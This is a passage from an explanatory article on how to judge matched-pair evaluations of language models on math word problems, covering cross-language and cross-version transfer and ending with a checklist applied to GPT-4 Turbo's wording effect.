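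This is stronger evidence about the model than a similar pattern of errors would be, because the researchers changed the proposed cause. However, switching off the detail-sensitive heads also reduced the models' accuracy more, so part of the lost similarity may reflect general damage. The researchers also couldn't do the same experiment on people, so their conclusion that people rely on pattern matching too is an inference from similar behavior. A child with limited working memory and a model with few relevant training examples could fail the same problems for unrelated reasons.

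### From the tested items to other cases

Every number in Opedal and colleagues' problems belongs in the calculation, and the solver never has to question whether the calculation makes sense. Strohmaier and colleagues call such problems *standard*. They call a problem *problematic* if the solver has to think about the real situation. In a famous example, a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, and children have to say how old the captain is. In the original 1980 study, 78% of first and second graders calculated an answer, such as 26 + 10 = 36.

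An effect measured on standard problems may be larger or smaller on problematic ones, so the evaluator needs new pairs of that kind.

Opedal and colleagues tested only English. They note that the human carry effect is stronger in languages such as German, which put the units before the tens ("two-and-forty" for 42). Translating the templates can also change the feature being tested, because another language may need a different word order for "fewer than".

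To show that an effect carries over from one language to another, the evaluator has to measure it in both and compare the two effects. Similar overall accuracy isn't enough. *NOLLI* (2026) compares models on logic puzzles in English and Korean and finds their accuracies equivalent within 10 points for all 12 models that scored well enough to compare. In a stricter check with 900 matched pairs, four models showed a significant difference, of at most 4.8 points. But a model could have the same average accuracy in both languages and still lose 2 points to inconsistent wording in one and 20 in the other.

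A newer version of a model may have different training data, a different reasoning setting or scores too close to 100% to show an effect. Pooling old and new models can hide these differences. Zeinfeld and colleagues combined responses from six chatbots whose overall scores formed two clusters, one for the older versions and one for the newer ones. An average over such a group may not describe either generation well.

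Even small changes to a model can alter its results on individual questions. Singh's two compressed versions of the same model had nearly the same accuracy, but their results differed on more than a sixth of the questions. An average effect may therefore carry over to a new version even if that version fails different problems. Since generated pairs are easy to rerun, there is seldom a good reason to assume that an old estimate still holds.

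### A checklist for published effects

The questions below apply to any effect measured with matched pairs. The right-hand column gives the answers for GPT-4 Turbo's 18-point wording effect, except in the last row, which uses the same model's carry result.

| Question | Answer for GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|
| What differs between the two items? | The comparison sentence, including the order of the names |
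| Which problems does the average cover? | Generated English word problems with one to five steps |
| Which prompt and settings? | Chain-of-thought prompting at temperature 0, with at most 256 tokens |
| What does the sign mean, and do the accuracies agree with it? | Positive means worse with inconsistent wording; 90.4% and 72.4% agree |
| Who checked the pairs? | Three of the researchers, who found no errors in 100 pairs |
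| How uncertain is the effect? | The discordant counts are missing, but the 95% interval can't be wider than 12.9 to 23.1 points |
| Could scoring explain it? | Possibly in part; the results table doesn't separate cut-off responses from wrong answers |
| How many tests did the researchers run? | 23 for this feature, of which 20 were significant |
| Does the conclusion depend on the scale? | The direction doesn't; a ranking against other models may |
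| Did anyone test the explanation? | No; the counts from public collections are only indirect evidence |
| Does the effect hold elsewhere? | Every other model in the study had an effect in the same direction, but newer models seem to be untested |
| If the result is null, what margin did the researchers set, and was accuracy well below 100%? | No margin, and accuracy was 99.6% on both versions |
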